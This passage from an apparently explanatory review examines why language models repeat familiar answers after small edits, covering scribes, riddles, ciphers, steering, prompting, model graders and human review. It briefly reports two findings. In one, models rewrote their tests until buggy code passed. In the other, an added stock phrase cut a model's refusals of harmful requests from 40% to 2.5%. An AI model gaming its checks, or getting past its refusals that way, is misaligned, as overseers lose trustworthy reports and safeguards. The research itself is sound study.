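It is hard to tell from the note alone why a reversal happened. The scribe may have misheard the conversation. Andrews, a clinician quoted by TechTarget, says scribes have difficulty telling "do" from "don't". Fox and colleagues grouped similar errors and found 16 false denials of swelling or redness. All 16 came from the two products that worked from audio, and none from the one that received a written transcript. That fits mishearing, but the 16 errors came from only four consultations, and the product with the transcript made fewer errors overall.

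The scribe may instead have fallen back on a stock phrase, since clinical notes often list symptoms that a patient denies. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example from simulated conversations about patients' medicines. An AI scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong. One was an allergy to prawns, which it recorded as "nil known", the usual entry for a patient without allergies. One way to test whether the usual entry caused the error would be to give the scribe a written transcript of the conversation, which rules out mishearing, and see whether "nil known" appears again.

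## Why the familiar answer wins

OpenAI's o1 gave the usual answer to the problem about the drifting boat. It may have recalled the original problem, given the word "drifting" too little weight, or taken it for a slip. All of these lead to the same 12 hours, so the wrong answer alone does not reveal the cause. The possible explanations do make different predictions about other cases:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
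|---|---|
| The model recalls a stored answer. | Errors repeat the original answer and are most common for the problems it remembers best. |
| The model favours text that is common in general. | Accuracy falls whenever the right answer is unusual text, even if the problem is new. |
| The model adds up surface cues and treats no condition as decisive. | The answer shifts gradually as a cue gets stronger, even where the cue should not matter. |
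| The model links a sentence pattern to a subject. | The usual answer survives a change of words as long as the pattern stays the same. |
| The model assumes that the user made a slip. | Errors become rarer when the prompt says that the wording is intended. |
| The test item is flawed. | Careful people give the "wrong" answer too. |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and results from earlier sections support several. Models were less likely to solve an altered riddle when they remembered the original better, which is consistent with recall. Their advice changed gradually with the distance to the car wash, as it would if they were adding up cues. The tests that fitted the original program could have come from recall or from a guess at what the programmer meant.

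### A preference for common text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a language model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which has a reasoning mode, on eleven tasks.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". The same procedure decodes every message, so a program that followed it would do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

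The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the sentence was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English with the right number of words.

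A rare task can make a model unreliable without making it repeat the familiar answer. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6. The right answer is 490.2, and the familiar formula would have given 622.4. GPT-4 came closer to a familiar-pattern error when it counted 30 letters instead of 29, because 30 is the more common number in text.

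Evidence of recall does not count against the frequency account, because McCoy and colleagues list memorisation and misleading correlations among the further effects of the same training. The cipher results also show that a model can favour likely text even when it has no well-known original to recall.

Reasoning reduced these effects without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Rare versions of tasks caused it far less trouble. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the usual first letter.

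The scores were nearly equal partly because some tasks were easy. But when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was equally accurate on common and rare acronyms but used more reasoning text for the rare ones. These results date from 2024 and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) also covers shift ciphers, and its step-by-step prompts helped most with the less common shifts.

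### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Questions about the same subject often share a grammatical pattern. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

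To find out how models learn such links, they gave three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, extra training on 21,606 examples. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the words, or used the pattern from a different kind of fact. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, as percentages of correct completions:

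| Change of wording | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

Swapping in opposites did no more harm than swapping in synonyms, while using a pattern from another subject cut accuracy by more than half. Memorisation doesn't explain these results, because a model that had simply memorised which names belong together should have done well throughout the table, and one that had memorised whole sentences should have done well only on the unchanged wording. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the link between pattern and subject can override meaning.

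The other two rows limit that conclusion. Accuracy fell to 13% when random words kept the pattern intact, so the pattern alone was not enough. The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of this experiment. The model still got 84% right when paraphrases broke the pattern. The training also tied each subject to a single pattern, a much stronger link than ordinary text contains.

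The evidence about models without this special training is weaker. When GPT-4o classified tweets as positive or negative after words were replaced with synonyms, it was right 69% of the time for familiar patterns and 36% for the others. But Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so the "unfamiliar" patterns were ones on which it had already failed. Some of the gap would therefore appear even without any link between pattern and subject. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these patterns, and they tested no reasoning models.

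A further experiment suggests that exact wording can matter more than grammar. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. With a standard phrase from a set of reasoning exercises added before each request, it refused only 2.5%. When synonyms were substituted into the phrase and its grammatical pattern stayed the same, it refused 36%.

### Recall and reasoning inside a model

Researchers can also look at what a model computes before it answers. At each stage of processing, or layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these numbers for the last token of each question. They averaged them over questions that call for reasoning, did the same for questions that call for recall, and subtracted:

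r = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions

The result, r, is a direction that leads from the typical state for recall to the typical state for reasoning. The researchers then changed the model's state, h, while it was answering:

new h = h + α × r

A positive α pushes the model towards the reasoning state and a negative α towards recall. They used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for recall questions, and chose the strength on separate validation questions. The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning mode. The table gives their accuracy before and after the change, in per cent:

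| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro | Factual recall (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0 → 53.1 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 36.2 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.5 → 12.3 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Most of the gains are small, but the researchers produced them by intervening in the computation, which is evidence that the direction affects the answers and is not merely correlated with them.

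The experiment most relevant to familiar-pattern errors used GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from the reasoning state lowered their accuracy more on these altered problems than on the originals. A slight push improved their scores on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were answering partly from memory. That is plausible, but the same push might also lower accuracy more on harder problems, and the researchers did not report whether the wrong answers matched the answers to the original problems.

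Recall is sometimes the better strategy. One question gives the speed of a sound wave in air as v and asks for the speed of a wave with four times the frequency. The speed stays the same, but Llama 3 8B calculated v/4. After the researchers pushed it towards recall, it answered v.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 400 questions of matched length. It separated mathematics problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%. Such a direction could partly reflect vocabulary. Hong and colleagues argue against this explanation for their models, because one direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in English and Chinese.

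Nabi also compared the model with a version that had received further training on mathematics through trial and error. The direction still separated the questions perfectly, but its similarity to the old direction averaged 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Developers therefore cannot assume that a direction found in one version of a model will work in the next. Nabi did not intervene in the model's computation, so the study does not refute Hong's main result.

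Neither study followed a single edited word through a model. Two results from earlier sections come closer. Parts of open models processed a "not" correctly before later parts overrode it, and the internal numbers for patched functions contained signs of the patch, but these signs did not affect the verdict. In those cases, the models' internal processing reflected the edit, but something else influenced the answer more.

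### Holding back a practised response

Psychologists have long used the Stroop task to study a similar conflict in people. Participants see colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They answer more slowly because reading is so well practised, but they remain accurate even on long lists.

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models the task as images of word lists. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a EurekAlert! press release about the later journal version, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 mismatched words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In one conversation, Claude received a list of 10 words without instructions and recognised the test, but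 named only 7 colours correctly.

The researchers conclude that the models lack executive control, the human ability to suppress an automatic response. The drop in accuracy on longer lists is ambiguous evidence, because a model might lose its place in a long list. Testing models on lists of coloured shapes without words would show how much of the drop comes from this. Mixed lists, in which some words matched their ink, provide stronger evidence, because accuracy on the mismatched words fell to almost zero. A model that had lost its place would still name some colours correctly by luck, so these errors probably came from reading the words instead of naming the ink colours.

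EurekAlert! reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no figures or reasoning settings. The link to edited riddles and contracts is also weak, because GPT-4o could mostly suppress the practised response when the list was short, whereas models make familiar-pattern errors in questions of one or two sentences.

### Right answers without the evidence

If a model answers from memory, removing information needed to work out the answer should make little difference. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested this in *Load-Bearing Context* with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in a little-known language with English translations, which contain everything the solver needs to work out the rules and translate new sentences.

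The researchers deleted one example from each puzzle, either at random or because it was the only one containing a word needed to answer a question. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example included *hoti*, meaning "is". The prompt told the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if they could not answer a question.

The targeted deletions lowered average scores only slightly, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4, from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, all on default settings. Small drops are expected because a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

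The models also rarely declined to answer because of a deletion. Across the 106 edited puzzles, Claude did so 21 times, Gemini twice and GPT-5.4 never. Claude declined about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so it was not clearly responding to the missing information.

For 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an edited version as on the original, although it had judged the edited version unsolvable in a separate check. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova suggest recall as one possible reason, since the puzzles and their solutions are public. But recall should leave a score unchanged, not raise it. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the increases may be chance. In 14 of the 21 cases the score stayed the same, which would also happen if Gemini had got the affected questions wrong both times.

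Majmudar and Filatova state that they cannot use their data to distinguish memorisation from knowledge of related languages or other shortcuts. A model might also work out a missing word from parts of it that appear in other examples. They propose writing new puzzles in extinct languages, because the solutions could not have been in the training data. Their edit, deleting an example, also differs from the one in the boat problem because the old translation is still correct. A model that gives it has ignored the instruction to rely on the examples but has not told the user anything false.

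### When the test is at fault

Some reported errors may come more from the test than from the model. In 2024 Dentella and colleagues reported that language models understood simple English statements less well than people. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reran the test and disputed this in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. One item states, in more convoluted wording, that Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed both of them, then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing Mary. But a reader might answer yes, because people often return a kiss and the question refers to the context.

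Forty percent of the items involved actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Both people and the weaker models made more errors on these items than on the others. Goldberg and colleagues re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that 25% had been marked too harshly or incorrectly.

Of the 120 human participants, those who could reread the statement while answering got 85% right, and those who could not got 73%. GPT-4 got 81% right, and a version of o1 got everything right. Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural. But someone checking a contract or a program can reread it, so 85% is the better comparison for that kind of work.

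The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), published in *Open Mind*, claims more broadly that apparent deficits may come from task design, marking and assumptions about how well people do. This is a fair objection to several results in earlier sections. For example, the results for the logic puzzles and Chinese school problems lack human scores, and the old diagnosis remains possible in the chest pain case.

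But a charitable reading of the question explains only part of the errors, because most errors on the Chinese school problems remained when the prompt ruled out mistakes in the wording. The objection is also weak for the altered riddles, because people who were new to them usually answered correctly.

It does not apply at all to predicting what a program prints, because running the program settles the answer. GPT-4o sometimes gave the original output for edited versions of common programs but almost never for edited versions of random ones, so the most likely cause is familiarity with the common programs or their names.

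## Prompts, reasoning modes and automatic checks as remedies

A remedy for familiar-pattern errors has to make the model's answer change when an edit changes the correct answer. Adding "always drive" to the prompt would correct every answer to the car wash question, but the model would then also advise driving 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. Testing only the car wash question would not reveal this flaw, so the most useful studies also test a version in which the car does not need to be there.

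### Prompts for the car wash question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of several instructions. One instruction was STAR, a template from job interview coaching, used here to have the model set out the situation, task, action and result.

| Added to the question | Answers that recommended driving (of 20) |
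|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
| The role and STAR | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

Information about where the car was helped much less than writing down the task. With the role and STAR, all 17 correct answers described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while the 3 wrong ones described it in terms of the person. Jo argues that writing the task down turns the unstated requirement into text that the model then takes into account. This is plausible, but a model that was already likely to recommend driving might also be more likely to describe the task in terms of the car.

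After each wrong or unclear answer, Jo also asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without STAR, the model then corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases. But the question reveals the answer, so it helps only users who have already noticed the error.

Jo's second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning mode off. With the ten-line STAR prompt alone, the model recommended driving in 100 of 100 answers. Jo then placed STAR inside an interview coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 answers with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 (30%) with another's.

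According to Jo, instructions such as "Lead with specifics" make the model answer before it has reasoned. In a separate manual trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through STAR, identified that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

The main trials fit this explanation less well. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model was not just reaching the right conclusion too late. With the second profile, 6 answers recommended driving and 7 mentioned the requirement, but only 2 did both. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either instruction could have interfered.

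Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 on the question without instructions, so it is unclear how much of the 100% came from STAR. Neither study included a version in which walking was the right answer.

### Prompts that add caution everywhere

Li and colleagues did include such versions when they tested prompts on CORE-100, the set of paired everyday scenarios. Three prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. With four models, this made 12 comparisons, which the researchers had registered in advance. They measured how much each prompt changed a model's selectivity:

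change in S = change in pA − change in pR

pA is the rate of cautious answers with the requirement, and pR is the rate without it. A prompt that raises both rates by the same amount makes the model more cautious but leaves selectivity unchanged.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
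| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 was statistically significant, and half of the changes were negative. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions, it chose the cautious option 0.4 points more often where the requirement applied and 4.9 points more often where it did not. Testing only items where the requirement applied would not have shown this harm.

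A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, worsened results more. Li and colleagues analysed this prompt separately because it hints at what the test measures. With it, DeepSeek R1 needlessly chose the cautious option 31 points more often, while its accuracy where the requirement applied hardly changed. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

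On HOB, the researchers' larger and less controlled set, listing the conditions made Llama 4 Scout worse at the problem the prompt was supposed to fix. Where the requirement applied, the share of prompts that Llama answered correctly all ten times fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall share still rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, because it rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on prompts without the requirement. GPT-5.4 improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of HOB prompt, which is hard to reconcile with its loss on CORE-100. The two sets differ in wording, format and marking, and Li and colleagues could not identify which difference was responsible.

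The format of CORE-100 may also have made the prompts less effective. It asks for the answer on the first line, so a model that does not reason beforehand has to choose before it can list any conditions, which is the order Jo considers harmful. This may help explain why none of the prompts helped GPT-5.4 much on errands like the car wash. Li and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as near its ceiling where a requirement applies, but it was right less than half the time when an object had to be at the destination. Each prompt raised its overall accuracy on items with a requirement by only 0.4 points.

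### Reasoning mode on and off

Models differ in size and training, so the best way to isolate the effect of a reasoning mode is to switch it on and off in the same model.

Comparisons of models with and without reasoning have had mixed results. Grok-4-1 usually answered the car wash question correctly with reasoning and never without it. Reasoning slightly raised the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the original Chinese school problems, but not on the edited versions. With reasoning, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models repeated the old answer less often after a number was changed, but they still sometimes did.

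None of these comparisons required a model to get both halves of a pair right to earn credit, and Li and colleagues did not vary the reasoning settings in their paired tests.

Results on other tasks also show that reasoning does not always help with close reading. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with reasoning on and off, using tasks about individual characters in a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen did better with reasoning off. Gemma scored almost the same in both modes on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. These tasks are not altered versions of familiar problems, so the results are only indirect evidence.

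Switching reasoning off may not remove it completely, because a model can still write out its steps in the answer. A comparison that relies only on the official switch may therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning. To address this, *Thinking Inertia* (2026), subtitled "LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To", distinguishes six settings. They range from having the reasoning mode on to having the researchers write the start of the answer themselves, up to the point where the result belongs, so that the model has no room to reason first.

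Models trained to reason reconsider their answers more often. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55% of responses, while the comparison models did so in 3 to 15%. Those figures come from standard test questions and do not show whether the corrections would catch an overlooked edit. Nezhurina and colleagues found that even a little extra training on written-out solutions to unrelated problems raised average scores on their problems about Alice's family, but scores still varied widely between versions with different numbers.

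Reasoning models have come closest to eliminating familiar-pattern errors when predicting what a program prints. DeepSeek-R1 almost never gave the old output for an edited program. But it failed most of the edited school problems, and it often kept the old diagnosis in MedEinst, where it had to weigh one changed finding against many others. On CORE-100 questions where an object had to be at the destination, it missed that requirement in 15% of its answers.

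### A second model as checker

A second model can check the first one's answer, but it needs accurate information about the version of the scenario being marked. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 answers under two sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 marked all 480 correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other set of instructions included background notes shared by both versions of a scenario. These notes stated the requirement, such as needing a vehicle for a drive-through, and named the tempting option that ignores it. The notes were wrong for the versions without the requirement, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong.

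Li and colleagues conclude that a grader told about a requirement enforces it even where it does not apply, but their counts suggest a different explanation. GPT-5.4 also marked wrong all 24 needlessly cautious answers to these versions in the sample, which a grader enforcing the requirement should have accepted. The notes probably contradicted the answer key, because the option they described as a mistake was now correct, and the grader rejected almost everything. Under either explanation, notes about the old version made the grader's marks on the new one useless.

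GPT-5.4 was given the correct answer, so the perfect marks under the other instructions do not show that it can find errors on its own. People asking for advice seldom have a correct answer to give the checker.

Correct notes did not make a grader fully reliable either. On HOB, the grader, Qwen3-32B, had notes that identified the items with the requirement removed. Two people independently marked the same answers, and they agreed with the grader on 87% and 75% of these items, compared with 89 to 97% of the other items.

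### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking several models and taking the majority answer works well if they make different errors. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

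For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. This evidence is weak, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

Models can also make errors with reasoning mode on. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave 100 questions in English and Turkish to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The models got 97.7% right. But when asked for the smallest human chromosome, they answered 22 in five of ten runs. Textbooks traditionally give that answer, but chromosome 21 is smaller. Another five runs all gave the same wrong answer for a woman's risk of carrying a gene for muscular dystrophy.

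The researchers report that the wrong answers matched on each of the five questions with more than one error. Three of these questions had only two errors each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages. Only the chromosome and muscular dystrophy questions clearly show different companies' models making the same error, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

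Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap more systematically for ten models used as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this means for n judges with an average correlation of r:

equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

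For these ten judges, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Ten matching verdicts are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. The formula treats all the judges as equally accurate, so it is an approximation.

Choosing better judges does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations for more accurate models, and for models that share a developer or basic design.

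Overlapping training text is a likely reason. All nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested could complete the echo riddle from memory, so a second model may well have memorized the same original as the first.

Telling the checker what to look for may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a specialised model for marking answers against set criteria. Jev's maker warns that it may read negation and words that limit a statement's scope too literally. Language models instructed to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. The researchers could not determine the cause, and the people who set the standard disagreed on some items.

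Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because, if the question has a single answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the errors they share. For familiar-pattern errors, the set should contain both edited and unedited versions.

### An agent that looks for deciding evidence

Chen and colleagues proposed a more structured remedy for the diagnostic errors in MedEinst. Their ECR-Agent uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, in a fixed sequence of steps:

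1. The model suggests several diagnoses and separately lists each of the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It links the findings to each disease, using notes from earlier cases.
3. It searches medical sources such as PubMed for findings that distinguish the diseases.
4. It asks what else the patient should have if each diagnosis were correct, and rereads the description to check.
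5. It scores the diseases and chooses one, also taking into account its first impression and similar past cases.

The score for a disease adds up the evidence for and against it:

score = a × matching findings − b × conflicting findings − c × expected findings that are missing

The weights a, b and c determine how much each type of evidence counts. In the chest pain case, the earlier blood clot would count as a match for a pulmonary embolism, and the lack of an earlier collapsed lung could count against a pneumothorax.

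The agent collected its notes and past cases from a separate set of training pairs with known diagnoses. When the agent got a training case wrong, GPT-5 gave it feedback and it tried again, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage results on the test pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Like the Bias Trap Rate, they count only pairs whose original case the system diagnosed correctly.

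| System | Original correct | Both correct | Kept the old diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Switched to the new diagnosis | Named a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| With the structured steps | 55.5 | 19.9 | 38.3 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| With the steps and the training cases | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |

The share of pairs with both diagnoses correct doubled, mainly because the agent diagnosed many more of the originals correctly. When it got the original right, it switched to the new diagnosis 34.8% of the time, only about 5 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B alone. The training cases did not improve this figure. They lowered the Bias Trap Rate, but the agent named a third disease more often.

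The training and test pairs also came from the same collection of simulated patients and went through the same editing process, so some of the gain may not carry over to real patients or other diseases.

Using several agents does not help by itself. Chen and colleagues also tested two existing systems in which agents running on Qwen3-32B work together, one of them through debate. These systems got both diagnoses right in 10.3% and 8.1% of pairs, fewer than Qwen3-32B got right alone.

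### Running and comparing programs

A computer can check code without asking a language model what the code does. The online shop's age check shows what three such methods catch. The original line is `if age >= 18`, where `age` is a whole number.

| New line | Type checker | Run with age 30 | Compare old and new for every age |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if age > 18` | Finds nothing | Allows the sale, as before | Finds a difference at 18 |
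| `if age >= "18"` | Reports that a number is compared with text | Stops with an error | Finds an error at every age |
| `if 18 <= age` | Finds nothing | Allows the sale, as before | Finds no difference |

A type checker examines code without running it and reports operations on the wrong kind of data. The quotation marks in the second line turn 18 into text, which Python cannot compare with a number in this way. Replacing `>=` with `>` causes no such conflict, so the type checker misses it. It would also miss two swapped arguments if both were numbers.

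Running the program shows what it does with a particular input. The test that expected 10 from the edited string counter would fail, but the failure would not show whether the test or the program is wrong. A model that rewrites its tests until they pass may end up with tests that expect the buggy output, as in the experiment with inserted bugs.

Comparing the old and new versions reveals a change in behaviour even if nobody has written down the correct result, but it requires both versions and an input on which they differ. A tester can easily try every age but not every possible list of strings. The 2016 Linux fix makes a difference only when a request for a work queue fails, so an ordinary run could give the same result before and after the patch. Comparing versions also doesn't show whether the shop meant to turn 18-year-olds away.

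Software can compare documents in a similar way. If the standard version of the carrier clause is available, a text comparison will show that "if" has replaced "unless", however familiar the rest of the sentence is. It will also list every harmless rewording, and a person still has to work out how the changes affect who pays for the broken glassware.

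## What human review catches and what it misses

In human review, a person checks a model's output and can reject it before it takes effect. A familiar-pattern error reads as fluently as a right answer, and a model will often repeat it confidently when asked again. A second model may make the same error because it learned from much the same text. People tend to fail on different items, so a person could catch errors that several models share. In the riddle experiments, people did better on the altered versions than on the originals, while every model did worse.

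The case for human review depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that reviewers notice small edits, and that seeing the model's answer first does not lead them to make the same error.

### Small changes that people overlook

Most people answer "two" to the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this error in *From Words to Meaning* (1981), and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. In their first experiment, people who knew the right name missed the wrong one in about 52% of cases. In the second, which asked people to judge whether statements were true, the figure was about 27%. Being asked to check probably helped, but the format also changed, from sentences shown on a screen for five seconds to printed booklets.

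The illusion also occurs with ordinary facts. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) give the example of readers who see nothing wrong when a text calls the Atlantic the largest ocean, though they later show they know it is the Pacific.

Making people read more carefully can also make them less accurate on questions that contain no error. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, when the font was hard to read, fewer people fell for the Moses question, but fewer also answered an undistorted question correctly. Some prompts similarly made models more cautious whether or not caution was needed.

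The best-known example in code is Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014. When a phone or computer opens a secure connection, the website signs a temporary key to prove that it is the site named in its certificate. Apple's code was supposed to check that signature. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```
if ((err = add_to_hash(parameters)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
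    goto fail;
/* the signature check comes here */
fail:
    return err;
```

The variable `err` is 0 as long as every step has succeeded, and `goto fail` jumps to the end. The first `goto fail` runs only if the step above it failed. The second is indented as if it belonged to the same condition, but it always runs, as *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (ImperialViolet, 2014) explains, because C ignores indentation and an `if` without braces controls only one statement. The program skips the signature check while `err` is still 0, so it reports success. An attacker who could intercept the connection could pose as the website.

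Bland reports in *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple* that the bug lasted 17 months, from September 2012 to February 2014, and affected hundreds of millions of devices. It is not known whether anyone at Apple reviewed the line, and Bland says an automatic merge of two versions may have produced it. The case shows that a tiny edit can remain in important code for a long time, but not how often reviewers miss one.

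Programmers disagreed about what would have caught the bug. ImperialViolet reports that two common compilers gave no warning about similar code on their usual "all warnings" setting, and recommends that a colleague review each change as it goes in. The post says a test would be difficult to write because the code runs so deep inside the connection process. Bland disagrees. Within a couple of hours, he moved steps that appeared six times in the file into one small function and wrote a test that exposed the bug. Apple could have used both code review and a test, and the test would not have depended on anyone's attention.

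### Programmers judging a model's work

Reviewers of AI-written code often have to judge something the model wrote about the code, such as an assertion. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition does not hold. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give an example for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. With shorter names, the assertion is:

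```
assert not result or any(abs(a - b) < limit
    for a in nums for b in nums if a != b)
```

The assertion is supposed to check that, if the result is true, the list contains two numbers that are close enough. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the program from comparing a number with itself, but it also skips two separate entries with the same value. For the list 2.0 and 2.0 with a limit of 0.5, the function correctly returns true because the difference is 0, but the assertion finds no pair of unequal numbers and stops the program. The assertion also checks nothing when the result is false.

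In an online experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They saw the function and a description of what it should do. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in judging both. Their score on the selectivity measure used for the everyday requests was 0.23, where 0 means that the judgement does not depend on whether the assertion is right.

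Explanations written by a model did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, yet they raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25. A reviewer who reads a model's explanation of its own answer may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Kaufman and Murali deliberately made the experiment hard by leaving out assertions with obvious faults. The programmers were also filling in a survey rather than reviewing code they would have to maintain. Running the example above on a list with two equal numbers would have revealed the error immediately.

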